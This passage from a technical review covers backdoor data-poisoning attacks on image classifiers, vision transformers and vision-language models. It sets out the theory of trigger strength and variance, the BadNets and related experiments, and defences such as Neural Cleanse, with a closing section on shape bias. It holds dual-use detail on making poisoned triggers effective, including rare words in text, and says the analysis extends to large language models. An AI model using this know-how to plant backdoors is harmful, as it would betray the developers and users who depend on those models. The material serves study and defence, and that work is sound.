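R is the learner's ordinary error on the poisoned distribution, which normally shrinks as the training set grows. T is the chance that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The theorem uses the larger of the two classes' T values. It also requires the trigger to be long enough compared with any difference between the class averages in the same direction.

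These bounds show which changes help an attack, but they can be too loose to predict its success. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, a quarter of the trigger's length is 0.125, or 1.25 standard deviations, so T is about 21%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first bound is then at least 4.2, although the error can't exceed 1. With a trigger of length 2, T falls below one in a million and the bound becomes informative. A companion theorem gives a lower limit on the error. If label-1 examples remain dense at the trigger's distance from their class average, some error persists however much data the learner has.

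The second bound concerns clean accuracy. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains it similarly. Its hypothesis is that, in an effective attack, adding data far from the original data barely changes the model's predictions for the original data. Xian and colleagues based it on kernel models, which predict by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the input. When such a model classifies an ordinary photograph, it gives almost no weight to a poisoned example far from that photograph. The paper also reports experiments on image benchmarks that support the hypothesis for neural networks. But a neural network doesn't weight its training examples by distance in this simple way, so distance is less of a guarantee.

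### Low-variance directions

In an image, a direction is a pattern of changes across the pixels, and moving further in that direction means adding more of the pattern. Clean images vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Wang and colleagues prove that if each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, a trigger of fixed length works best when it points in the direction of lowest variance.

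What matters is the trigger's length in standard deviations, whose square is ηᵀΣ⁻¹η. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. In the one-dimensional example this quantity is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 1, and 25 when it is 0.1. (The proof in the 2023 version tells the attacker to minimise it, but the theorem follows from maximising it.)

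Four neighbouring pixels show why the direction matters. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The variance is 3.7 along the direction that brightens all four equally, and 0.1 along the direction that brightens two diagonal pixels and darkens the other two, as in a chequerboard. A chequerboard change moves the image about six times as many standard deviations as a uniform change of the same length. This favours fine patterns over smooth ones, which conflicts with the usual argument for low-frequency triggers.

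In these theorems, a trigger's length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a faint pattern across a whole picture can be longer than a bold patch. Adding 0.1 to each of 10,000 pixels gives a length of 10, while adding 1 to each of 25 pixels gives a length of 5. This difference in length may be one reason Blended was easier to learn than BadNets in several of the earlier comparisons.

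The theory also predicts that the minimum length grows with the number of training examples, n. Along the lowest-variance direction, an attack succeeds if the squared length exceeds one constant times ln n and fails if it falls below a smaller constant times ln n. Both constants are proportional to the variance in that direction. Going from 10,000 to 100 million examples doubles ln n, so the required length rises by only about 41%.

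A fixed trigger can still work on large datasets. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's errors, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrink at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's errors on clean inputs. This standard gets stricter as the unpoisoned model's errors shrink, so even a small fixed overlap eventually causes the attack to fail it. An attacker who needs a 95% success rate doesn't have to meet that standard.

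Low-variance directions may also help a defender who has trusted clean data. If the defender rescales each direction by its standard deviation in the clean data, a shift that is almost invisible in the original pixels can stand out. But the smallest variances are hard to estimate reliably when images have thousands of dimensions and clean examples are limited.

### Empty directions and absent words

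In the extreme case, clean data don't vary at all in some direction. Suppose every training photograph is grey, so its red, green and blue values are equal at each pixel. The clean data then occupy a subspace, a lower-dimensional slice of all possible images, and any tint moves a photograph out of it. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger in such a direction succeeds no matter how small it is. They suggest that this explains why triggers can work even when people can't see them, because real images may lie close to such a subspace.

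The proof assumes that the learner's error on poisoned data shrinks as fast as its error on clean data. This is a strong assumption when the trigger is tiny, because the learned function has to change from one label to the other over a very short distance. With a limited training set, or a penalty on abrupt changes, a real model may not learn such a sharp change. The theorem is better read as showing that clean data don't prevent a model from learning the backdoor than as a guarantee that any model will learn it.

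A word that never appears in clean text is similar to the tint. Suppose a developer represents each text by how often it contains each word in the vocabulary. If no clean text contains a particular word, all the clean texts lie in the subspace where that word's count is 0. Inserting the word once moves a text one unit out of that subspace. Unlike a tint, a word can't be arbitrarily faint, so the model doesn't have to detect a tiny change.

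Counting contradicting examples leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are about 10,000 clean reviews and 50 poisoned ones, and the trigger word appears once in each poisoned review and at most once in each clean review.

| Share of clean reviews with the word | Clean reviews with it | Poisoned reviews with it | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | About 5,000 | 50 | 2 standard deviations |
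| One in a thousand | About 10 | 50 | About 32 standard deviations |
| None | 0 | 50 | No finite value, since the deviation is 0 |

The training data contains thousands of reviews showing that the word does not imply the attacker's label in the first case, and none in the last.

Language models complicate this because they represent text with learned vectors rather than word counts. A tokenizer may also split an invented word into familiar pieces, so that only their combination is rare. A word absent from the developer's data may have been common in earlier training. A symbol's rarity therefore depends on its measured token frequency in the relevant dataset.

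Wang and colleagues extend the subspace result to generative models. They used a diffusion model that drew handwritten digits from the labels 0 to 9, and added a new label, "10", paired with pictures of a 7 that had a square in the corner. The model learned to draw these pictures for the new label with a mean squared error below 0.01, and its pictures for the original labels stayed equally close to the clean ones. The trigger was the label, and the square was part of the output. No clean example used that label, so nothing in the clean data conflicted with the new pairing. In the conference version, published under the same title, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) say that the analysis also applies to large language models.

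### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

The results so far assume that the trigger is the same in training and in use. An attacker may have less freedom to choose the trigger in use, for instance because the size of a sticker on a stop sign is limited. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the strength of the test trigger and vary that of the training trigger.

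In the model, clean data comes from a mixture of two Gaussians with the same covariance, centred on μ for class +1 and on −μ for class −1. The attacker adds αv to some class −1 examples, which make up a share φ of the training set, and relabels them +1. The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is the trigger's strength in training.

The classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. A penalty of size λ discourages large weights. In the analysis, the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, because image datasets often don't have far more examples than pixels.

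The trigger alignment, h(α), is the average amount by which one unit of the trigger raises the score of an input. For a squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, it is approximately:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A = τφ · g_vv · [1 + 2τ(1 − φ) · g_μμ]

B = 1 + τ · g_μμ

C = τφ · g_vv · [1 + τ(1 − φ) · g_μμ]

τ depends on the penalty, the covariance, and the ratio of dimensions to examples, but not on α. g_μμ reflects how easily the classifier can use the class difference, and g_vv reflects how easily it can use the trigger's direction. If v is a principal direction of the clean data with variance s², then g_vv = 1/(λ + τs²), so lower variance makes g_vv larger. The leading-order formula therefore gives the highest alignment when v is the direction of minimum variance.

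When α is small, h(α) rises roughly in proportion to it. When α is large, the squared term dominates and h(α) falls. The peak is at α = √(B/C), where the alignment is A/(2√(BC)). With τ = 1, g_μμ = 1 and φ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Training strength α | Alignment, g_vv = 1 | Alignment, g_vv = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

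Raising g_vv from 1 to 4 moves the peak from α ≈ 4.5 to α ≈ 2.3 and doubles its height from about 0.16 to 0.33. If the penalty is negligible, this increase in g_vv corresponds to halving the standard deviation in the trigger's direction. The advantage disappears at high strengths because g_vv appears in both A and C and nearly cancels.

Squared loss causes this decline because it trains the classifier to give each poisoned example a score of 1. If the training trigger is very strong, a small weight on its direction is enough to reach that score, so the classifier doesn't learn a larger one. A weaker trigger at test time then has too little effect. Logistic loss, a common alternative, produces a similar decline because it barely changes the weights once the classifier is confident about the poisoned examples.

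Suppose g_vv = 1 and the test trigger has a strength of 4. If the training trigger had a strength of 4.5, the test trigger adds about 0.66 to the scores of class −1 inputs, which average about −0.47 without it. The average becomes positive, so most triggered inputs receive the attacker's label. If the training trigger had a strength of 20, the test trigger adds only 0.28 to an average of −0.49. The average stays negative, so most triggered inputs keep their correct label.

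This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger triggers work better, because they enlarge the trigger in both training and testing. In Flynn and colleagues' formula, when the trigger has the same strength α in both, its push is αh(α), which keeps rising with α towards A/C, about 1.49 in this example.

The two theories do differ on very small triggers. With a penalty on weights, g_vv can't exceed 1/λ, even when clean data don't vary at all in the trigger's direction. If λ = 0.1 and the other values stay the same, a trigger of strength 0.1 in both training and testing adds only about 0.007 to the score, far too little to overcome an average of −0.45. An arbitrarily small trigger can work only in a more flexible model than this one.

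Flynn and colleagues also find that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. Poisoned examples with a strong trigger are easy to fit, so they distort the weights on ordinary features less. In a linear classifier with unlimited data, the stronger ordinary weights would hardly affect accuracy, because scaling up every weight leaves the sign of the score unchanged. With limited data, the weights also contain random error, which matters less when the ordinary signal is stronger.

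### Tests of the theory

Wang and colleagues simulated two classes of points whose centres lay on a horizontal line, with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Longer triggers reduced the error, and vertical triggers gave the lowest error on triggered inputs. That fits the theory, but vertical was also the only direction tested that was perpendicular to the line between the classes. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of low variance from the effect of being perpendicular to that line.

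On real images, the researchers brightened a corner patch and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased that rate from 87% to 99%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 90% to 93%, as the theory would predict if the poisoned images had become easier to tell from clean ones.

Their evidence about direction is weaker. They compared BadNets with WaNet and two other attacks by dividing the change in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation. The other three attacks changed low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did, which they take as support for the theory. But dividing by a small standard deviation makes a change look larger even when an attack alters every dimension equally. The comparison also doesn't isolate direction, because the attacks differ in other ways and WaNet's warp isn't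 a constant shift.

Flynn and colleagues tested the effect of direction more directly. They first trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on about 9,600 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, each made up of 3,072 numbers. They also trained one on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariance. With a fixed test trigger, the attack success rate rose and then fell as the training trigger became stronger. The results for both datasets closely matched the theory, which suggests that the Gaussian assumption doesn't cause the peak.

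The researchers then trained ResNet-18, a deep network that their proofs don't cover, on 25 splits of the images. The attack success rate also peaked at a finite training strength, and clean accuracy rose. In another test, they kept the trigger's strength constant and used 20 principal directions of the clean data as triggers, from high variance to low. Attacks in low-variance directions worked best. This is good evidence that variance matters beyond linear models, although it comes from one network and one pair of classes.

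### What rarity leaves open about transfer

Both theories assume a constant trigger, a kind of static trigger that adds the same vector to every input. A patch that overwrites pixels is static but not constant, because the change it makes depends on the pixels it replaces. Since every triggered image ends up with identical values in the patched area, the theories may underestimate how easily a model can learn a patch.

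The main classification results also cover only two classes. The exact formula for trigger alignment applies to linear models, and Wang and colleagues include other learners only by assuming that those learners learn the poisoned data well enough. Both proofs assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, apart from the trigger, so they do not directly cover domain transfer.

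The one-dimensional example shows why a separate argument is needed. Compare two triggers:

- The first adds 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- The second adds 5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1.

Each trigger moves inputs by five standard deviations, so with a boundary at the midpoint, each works on about 99.4% of inputs from the original domain. If inputs from a new domain are 0.3 lower along both directions, the first trigger works on only about 31% of them, while the second still works on nearly 99%.

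The two triggers are equally rare in the training data, but the smaller one has less margin for error when the domain changes. A change of domain might affect high-variance directions more, though, which would reduce or reverse this difference. Predicting transfer therefore requires knowing both how much the clean training data vary along the trigger's direction and how the new domain differs from the old one in that direction.

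Blended might have survived the restyling of the training images, while WaNet's subtle warp did not, because Blended changes the images more. But Liang and colleagues didn't measure how much either trigger changed the images compared with the restyling.

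## Fixed patches and when they fail

A patch's rarity explains why clean data don't weaken its link to the target label, but not how a network detects the patch or why the same network can miss it after a small change. Research on both questions starts with *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits and a detector of street signs.

### The BadNets experiments

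The digit classifier was a small network that reached 99.5% accuracy without poison. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small group of them, in a corner that is always dark in clean images. In the first test, the researchers relabelled triggered images of one digit as another, trying all 90 possible pairs with the single pixel. The poisoned model missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered test images. In the second test, they relabelled each triggered digit as the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. This also worked more than 99% of the time, although the model had to recognise the digit and then change the answer instead of linking the trigger to a single label.

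The street-sign detector was trained on 8,612 US images to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were digital stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack was meant to make the detector label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Sticker | Stop signs classified as speed limits | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | – | 90.0% |
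| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Some of the damage doesn't show up in the averages. With the bomb trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a developer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

Both experiments test whether a trigger works on unseen inputs from the same source as the training data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This suggests a small degree of domain transfer, from digital stickers to a physical one, but the evidence is only one photograph.

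The Swedish experiment tested whether the trigger still works after part of a model is retrained. The researchers took a US detector that made random errors on signs with the yellow square, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, a gap of 13.3 percentage points. A model trained without poisoned data had a gap of 2.5 points, because a sticker makes signs slightly harder for any model to read.

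The better-known drop of 25% comes from a model in which the researchers had also strengthened the neurons that respond to the trigger. It scored 45.1% on triggered images, compared with 70.2% for the honest model. Because the researchers strengthened those neurons by editing weights directly, the 25% figure overstates how well the poisoned data alone made the backdoor persist. Neither figure measures transfer between architectures, because the Swedish model inherited its convolutional layers from the US one.

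### How a convolutional network learns a patch

A convolutional network slides many small filters, each a grid of weights, across an image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results.

Suppose a patch consists of 25 pixels with values of +1 or −1, and a filter's weights have the same pattern. The filter multiplies each pixel by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The sum is 25 when the filter lies exactly over the patch. Over 25 random pixels, it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 5. If sums below 20 are ignored, the filter still responds to the patch, but it responds to only about one in 100,000 random arrangements. Real pixels aren't random, but the example shows how a single filter can pick out a fixed pattern.

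Training produces such a filter because the patch is the only feature the poisoned examples share. In the yellow-square example, a poisoned photograph of a horse in a field also links the mane and the grass to "cat", but clean pictures of horses and fields undo those links. The model then needs only a detector for the square and a strong connection from it to "cat".

Gu and colleagues found traces of this in their models. In the digit classifiers, some first-layer filters were dedicated to the trigger. The street-sign detectors had no such filters, which the researchers attribute partly to stickers appearing at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in the detectors' last convolutional layer responded only when a sticker was present. The same neurons responded in the Swedish model, as expected, because retraining had not changed those layers.

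A patch is not equally easy for every model to learn. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, trained classifiers to minimise:

loss on clean examples + β · loss on poisoned examples + λ · penalty on large weights

The researchers raised β, the weight given to the poisoned examples, from 0 to 1. If the loss on triggered test inputs falls quickly as β starts to rise, the model learns the backdoor easily. Larger triggers, more poisoned examples and more flexible models all sped up this learning. With a strong enough penalty on complexity, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean data but barely learned the backdoor, because it required a more complex decision rule than the penalty allowed. Much of this evidence comes from simple two-class classifiers, although the researchers also tested two deep networks.

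### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares instead of sliding filters across the whole picture in this way. It turns each square into a token, which is a list of numbers. Attention then moves information between tokens. In the standard design, an extra summary token collects information from the others, and the model bases its prediction on that token.

A fixed patch therefore starts out in one or a few tokens. The model has to detect it there and pass the information on to the summary token. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, traced this process in models that others had already poisoned. For each layer, they subtracted the model's activations on clean images from its activations on the same images with the trigger, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the trigger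 inside the model.

Adding this direction to all the tokens of a clean image could activate a patch backdoor from the earliest layers. Adding it only to the summary token worked only in much later layers, after the model had moved the information there. With WaNet and other subtle attacks that alter the whole image, the information reached the summary token earlier. The researchers suggest that the model can detect those changes in each token separately, whereas detecting a patch depends on position. The patch results were similar in DeiT and Swin, two other transformer designs, though Swin has no summary token, so the researchers used the average of its tokens instead.

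They also removed the direction from the weights of 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. A transformer thus seems to learn a compact internal signal for the trigger, similar to the one in convolutional networks, though the signal takes a different route to the output.

### Which results hold across models and datasets

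*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared four triggers on three convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10 and 4,242 larger photographs of flowers. Two triggers used the same black square, one in a fixed place and the other in random places. The other two covered the whole picture, one with a faint sine wave and the other with a pattern built from directions in which the clean images vary little. In each run, poisoned images replaced 10% of the target class, which is about 1% of CIFAR-10 and 2% of the flowers.

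| Trigger | Flowers: ResNet-50 | Flowers: NasNet | Flowers: NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10: NasNet | CIFAR-10: NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, fixed place | 75% | 65% | 33% | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Square, random place | 64% | 58% | 15% | 61% | 53% | 43% |
| Sine wave | 24% | 18% | 14% | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| Low-variance pattern | 26% | 6% | 12% | 55% | 6% | 16% |

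The fixed square is the most consistent trigger in the table, but its success on flowers ranges from 33% to 75% depending on the network. The sine wave's success depends even more on the dataset. The low-variance pattern did worst in five of the six columns, although the statistical theory favours such directions. This isn't a fair test of the theory, because the triggers differed in strength as well as direction.

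Abad and colleagues ran a much larger study of patches, with 11,120 backdoored models. They varied the patch's size, position and colour, and the amount of poisoned data, across four convolutional networks and three datasets. Size had the clearest effect. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a modest increase in size raised the attack success rate against ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. For large patches, adding more poisoned examples made little difference.

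Position and colour had no consistent effect. Small patches worked worse in the middle of the picture than in the corners on CIFAR-10 and the digit dataset MNIST, but better in the middle on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The researchers think the results differ because objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred. Black patches failed in the corners of digit images, which fits the rarity account, since thousands of clean images across all labels already had the same black corner.

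The study's finding that AlexNet resists patches may partly reflect the setup. The researchers started from pre-trained networks and froze most of their layers. They left the normalisation layers trainable in the other three networks, but AlexNet has none, so less of it could change. The attack success rate on AlexNet was nearly 0% in this setup. It rose when the researchers let more of the network change, though small patches still mostly failed.

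*BadDet+* (2026) tested square triggers on two object detectors, the convolutional FCOS and the transformer-based DINO. It reports that replacing a blue square with a green, red, yellow or multicoloured one barely changed the attack's success on either detector. Red and yellow also occur on the traffic signs in that dataset, so a trigger's colour evidently doesn't have to be rare if the whole pattern is. For vision-language models, Lyu reports that an attack remained effective with patches of four sizes in six positions.

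Models of many designs can therefore learn the same kind of patch from poisoned data, and larger patches are generally easier to learn. How reliably a patch works depends on the dataset, the network and how much of the network the developer trains. These results mostly concern patches that keep the same appearance and position in training and testing. A model that can learn a patch in any of five positions may not respond if someone moves the patch after training.

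### What happens when the patch changes

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-grey square in one corner of the poisoned images, then moved the square in the test images. A shift of two or three pixels, less than 10% of the image's width, cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

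A filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs, but the layers after it can treat each location differently. In the digit network from the BadNets experiments, the last filters produce a 4 × 4 grid of responses, and the next layer has separate weights for each cell. If every poisoned image has the patch in the bottom-right cell, training strengthens only the connections from that cell. Moving the patch can also change how it lines up with the grid. ResNet-34, one of the two networks Li and colleagues used, instead averages over the whole grid before it classifies, so its earlier layers must encode position in some other way, perhaps by detecting the patch together with the edge of the image.

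Darkening the grey pixels sharply weakened the backdoor, but brightening them did not weaken it. A simple detector would behave like this, because a fainter patch gives a smaller sum that may not reach the threshold, while a brighter patch gives a sum that still exceeds it.

The researchers used this fragility as a defence by either flipping each image or shrinking it slightly and padding the edges before the model classified it. The table gives attack success rates for VGG-19, then ResNet-34.

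| Attack | No defence | Flipped | Shrunk and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100%, 100% | 1.1%, 0.8% | 1.6%, 1.5% |
| Blended | 100%, 100% | 0.9%, 0.8% | 1.8%, 1.8% |
| Clean-label attack | 95.6%, 98.7% | 95.7%, 98.8% | 3.7%, 4.8% |

Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, and shrinking lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Flipping had no effect on the clean-label attack, probably because its trigger looks much the same when mirrored. Attackers can make triggers more robust by varying them during training, so the defence works best against triggers that stayed the same throughout training.

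Blended survived the restyling of OpenFlamingo's training pictures better than the other triggers, yet here a flip disabled it. A trigger can therefore keep working after a large change to the surrounding picture but fail after a small change to its own geometry.

The patch was always in the same corner in the poisoned examples, so the model could learn that position as part of the rule. The artistic style played the same role in the OpenFlamingo tests.

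Variation in training can make the rule broader, but it can also make the trigger less effective. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, a square that appeared in random places succeeded 7 to 24 points less often than one in a fixed place. It was evidently easier for the models to learn to respond to the square in one place than to recognize it anywhere in the image.

Transformers may tolerate a moved patch better than convolutional networks do. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, found that a patch worked only near its original location in a small convolutional network, but also worked in neighbouring squares of the image in a vision transformer. The convolutional network classified tiny CIFAR-10 images, while the transformer was pre-trained and classified much larger photographs, so the difference might come from the data or the training rather than from attention.

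### When the rest of the image is hard to learn

If a model learns a patch because nothing else explains the poisoned labels, it should rely on the trigger more when the other features are less useful. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Across groups of poisoned images, the trigger worked more often the harder the images were for a model to classify from their ordinary content.

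This fits the earlier point that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. The trigger in this test was a wave across the whole image rather than a patch, so the result is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for any claim about patches.

Truong and colleagues found related evidence by comparing patch-poisoned images from one class with the same number from all classes except the target. On the flower photographs, using many classes raised the black square's success rate from 54% to 72% in ResNet-50, from 37% to 71% in NasNet, and from 13% to 35% in NasNet-Mobile. The researchers suggest that models learn a trigger better when it is spread over many classes. Another possibility is that a model trained with the square only on daisies learned a narrower rule about daisies with squares. In both explanations, variety in the rest of the picture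 helps the model separate the patch from its background. Neither this experiment nor the clean-label one tested a new domain.

### Searching for the patch

A defender can also search for a fixed patch. If one small pattern makes a model label almost any picture "cat", the search may find it even when the defender has never seen a poisoned image. This defence is called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes it as a search for the smallest change that consistently produces a chosen wrong label.

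The defender takes some clean pictures and, for each possible label, searches for the pattern and mask that minimise:

average loss for that label on the altered pictures + λ · size of the mask

The first term rewards patterns that make the model output the label, and the second penalises patterns that cover a lot of the picture. The search usually has to change much of the image to reach a label without a backdoor, because it must hide the real object or imitate another one. It can reach the attacker's label with a smaller change by using the shortcut that the poison created.

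Suppose the search on the animal classifier finds masks of 180, 190 and so on up to 260 pixels for nine labels, but a mask of only 20 pixels for "cat". The median size is 215 pixels, and the median distance from it is 25. "Cat" is 195 pixels from the median size, which is 7.8 times the median distance, while the next farthest label is only 1.8 times the median distance away. The defender would flag the model and name "cat" as the likely target.

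The method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, more than half of the programme's datasets suited this approach. The report adds that the search can be slow, and that it works less well when several triggers lead to one label or when a trigger looks like ordinary content. The "natural backdoors" in unpoisoned models could also cause false alarms, because they are small patterns that change many predictions.

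Even for simple patches, detection depends on the network. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on four CIFAR-10 models that had learned the same green patch. It detected the backdoor and identified the correct target label in ResNet and AlexNet. In GoogLeNet it detected the backdoor but identified the wrong label, and in VGG it missed the backdoor. It also flagged some models poisoned with WaNet, which has no local patch, but didn't correctly identify the target label.

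The pattern that the search recovers may look nothing like the attacker's. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) distinguishes finding the original trigger from finding any pattern that activates the same backdoor. The two can differ because a network that learned a looser rule than "yellow square means cat" will respond to other patterns that fit the rule. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that defenders have repaired models by training them to ignore even inexact patterns, and that once the target label is known, using random images as stand-in triggers can cut the attack success rate below 30%. It still argues for accurate reconstruction, because when an attacker has hidden the trigger among the ordinary features of the pictures, an imprecise search may recover those features instead.

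Some defences do not rely on an assumption about the trigger's size. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) observed that models tend to be more confident about poisoned training examples than about clean ones. Their method takes the examples that a model assigns to a label most confidently and searches for a patch that changes those predictions. If the label is the attacker's target, the easiest way to change them is to cover the trigger. That patch has little effect on the low-confidence examples, which mostly contain no trigger. For an ordinary label, the patch has to disrupt real features, so it also changes the low-confidence predictions. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method requires access to the training data.

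Defences designed for convolutional networks often do worse on transformers, according to Karayalçin and colleagues. Defences that look for unusual attention can catch a patch in a transformer, because the patch draws attention to one place, but they work poorly against triggers spread across the picture. The researchers' own check, which examines only a model's weights, easily detected WaNet, whose trigger is spread across the picture, but could not detect patch triggers.

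## Shape bias in vision models

Liang and colleagues chose an oval mark for their own attack partly because research suggested that vision-language models recognise objects by shape. They mention this reason only in passing, but the argument seems to be that a plain geometric mark should keep working when a picture's style changes, because its outline stays the same and the models rely more on shape than on surface texture.

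### The cue-conflict test

Shape bias is a model's tendency to classify by outline when outline and texture conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The set has 1,280 pictures from 16 categories. Later studies leave out the 80 in which shape and texture belong to the same category.

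If a model calls the picture a cat, that counts as a shape answer. "Elephant" counts as a texture answer, and the score ignores anything else:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Here are three imaginary models tested on 1,200 pictures.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 560 | 400 | 30% |
| B | 24 | 56 | 1,120 | 30% |
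| C | 240 | 160 | 800 | 60% |

Models A and B get the same score, although B recognises almost nothing. Model C recognises no more shapes than A but scores twice as high because it is worse at recognising textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise both problems in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and recommend measuring a model's sensitivity to each cue separately.

In the original experiment, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. The convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, mostly chose the texture. Their shape bias was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

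Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 16.4% for a network trained on ordinary photographs and tested on the repainted ones.

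That result is relevant to the OpenFlamingo experiments, in which training on a single artistic style left most image triggers much weaker on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used thousands of styles, which made style an unreliable cue for the network. The variety of styles may therefore matter more for transfer than the outline of an object.

### Where texture bias comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the design of these networks makes them prefer texture. In one test, they used large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as those trained to name the small ones, so these networks can learn shape when the labels require it.

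The training data had a much larger effect. Developers usually train on random crops of each photograph, which often cut through an object's outline. With random crops, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% when the researchers always cropped the centre. Larger crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training together raised the shape bias to 62.2% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 71.1%.

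The researchers could also recover shape information from the inner layers of networks that classified by texture, so a low shape bias doesn't mean that a network can't detect outlines. Even a texture-biased network might learn to use an outline if doing so helped it fit the poisoned labels.

### How the test pictures affect the score

In the original pictures, the elephant skin covers both the cat and the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) faded the background to white and measured the bias again. It compared each picture with one that had the same shape and one that had the same texture, and checked which of the two was closer in the model's internal representation.

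ResNet-50 favoured the shape match in only 2% of trials with the textured background, but favoured shape slightly more often than texture when the background was white. The vision transformers, including CLIP, scored 70% to 80%. Scores also changed with the object's size and position, and were lower for unfamiliar shapes. Even networks with random weights showed a fairly strong shape bias, so a high score on this test may not reflect anything the model has learned.

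*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that masking the background texture raised the score about as much as training on stylised images did.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel.

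However, the comparison is uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The network may therefore rely on texture more than one would infer from the 80% figure. Training also matters, since a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under the finer shuffle.

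Kim and colleagues built a new set of pictures with cleaner shape and texture cues and allowed any label the models had learned as an answer. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, almost an even balance. The 2018 finding is best read as describing how certain networks responded to certain pictures. Researchers still use the original score, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

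### Shape bias in vision-language models

Liang and colleagues cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) for their claim about shape bias. This study tested a wide range of vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024 on the cue-conflict pictures. The models either chose one of the 16 categories or wrote a short description.

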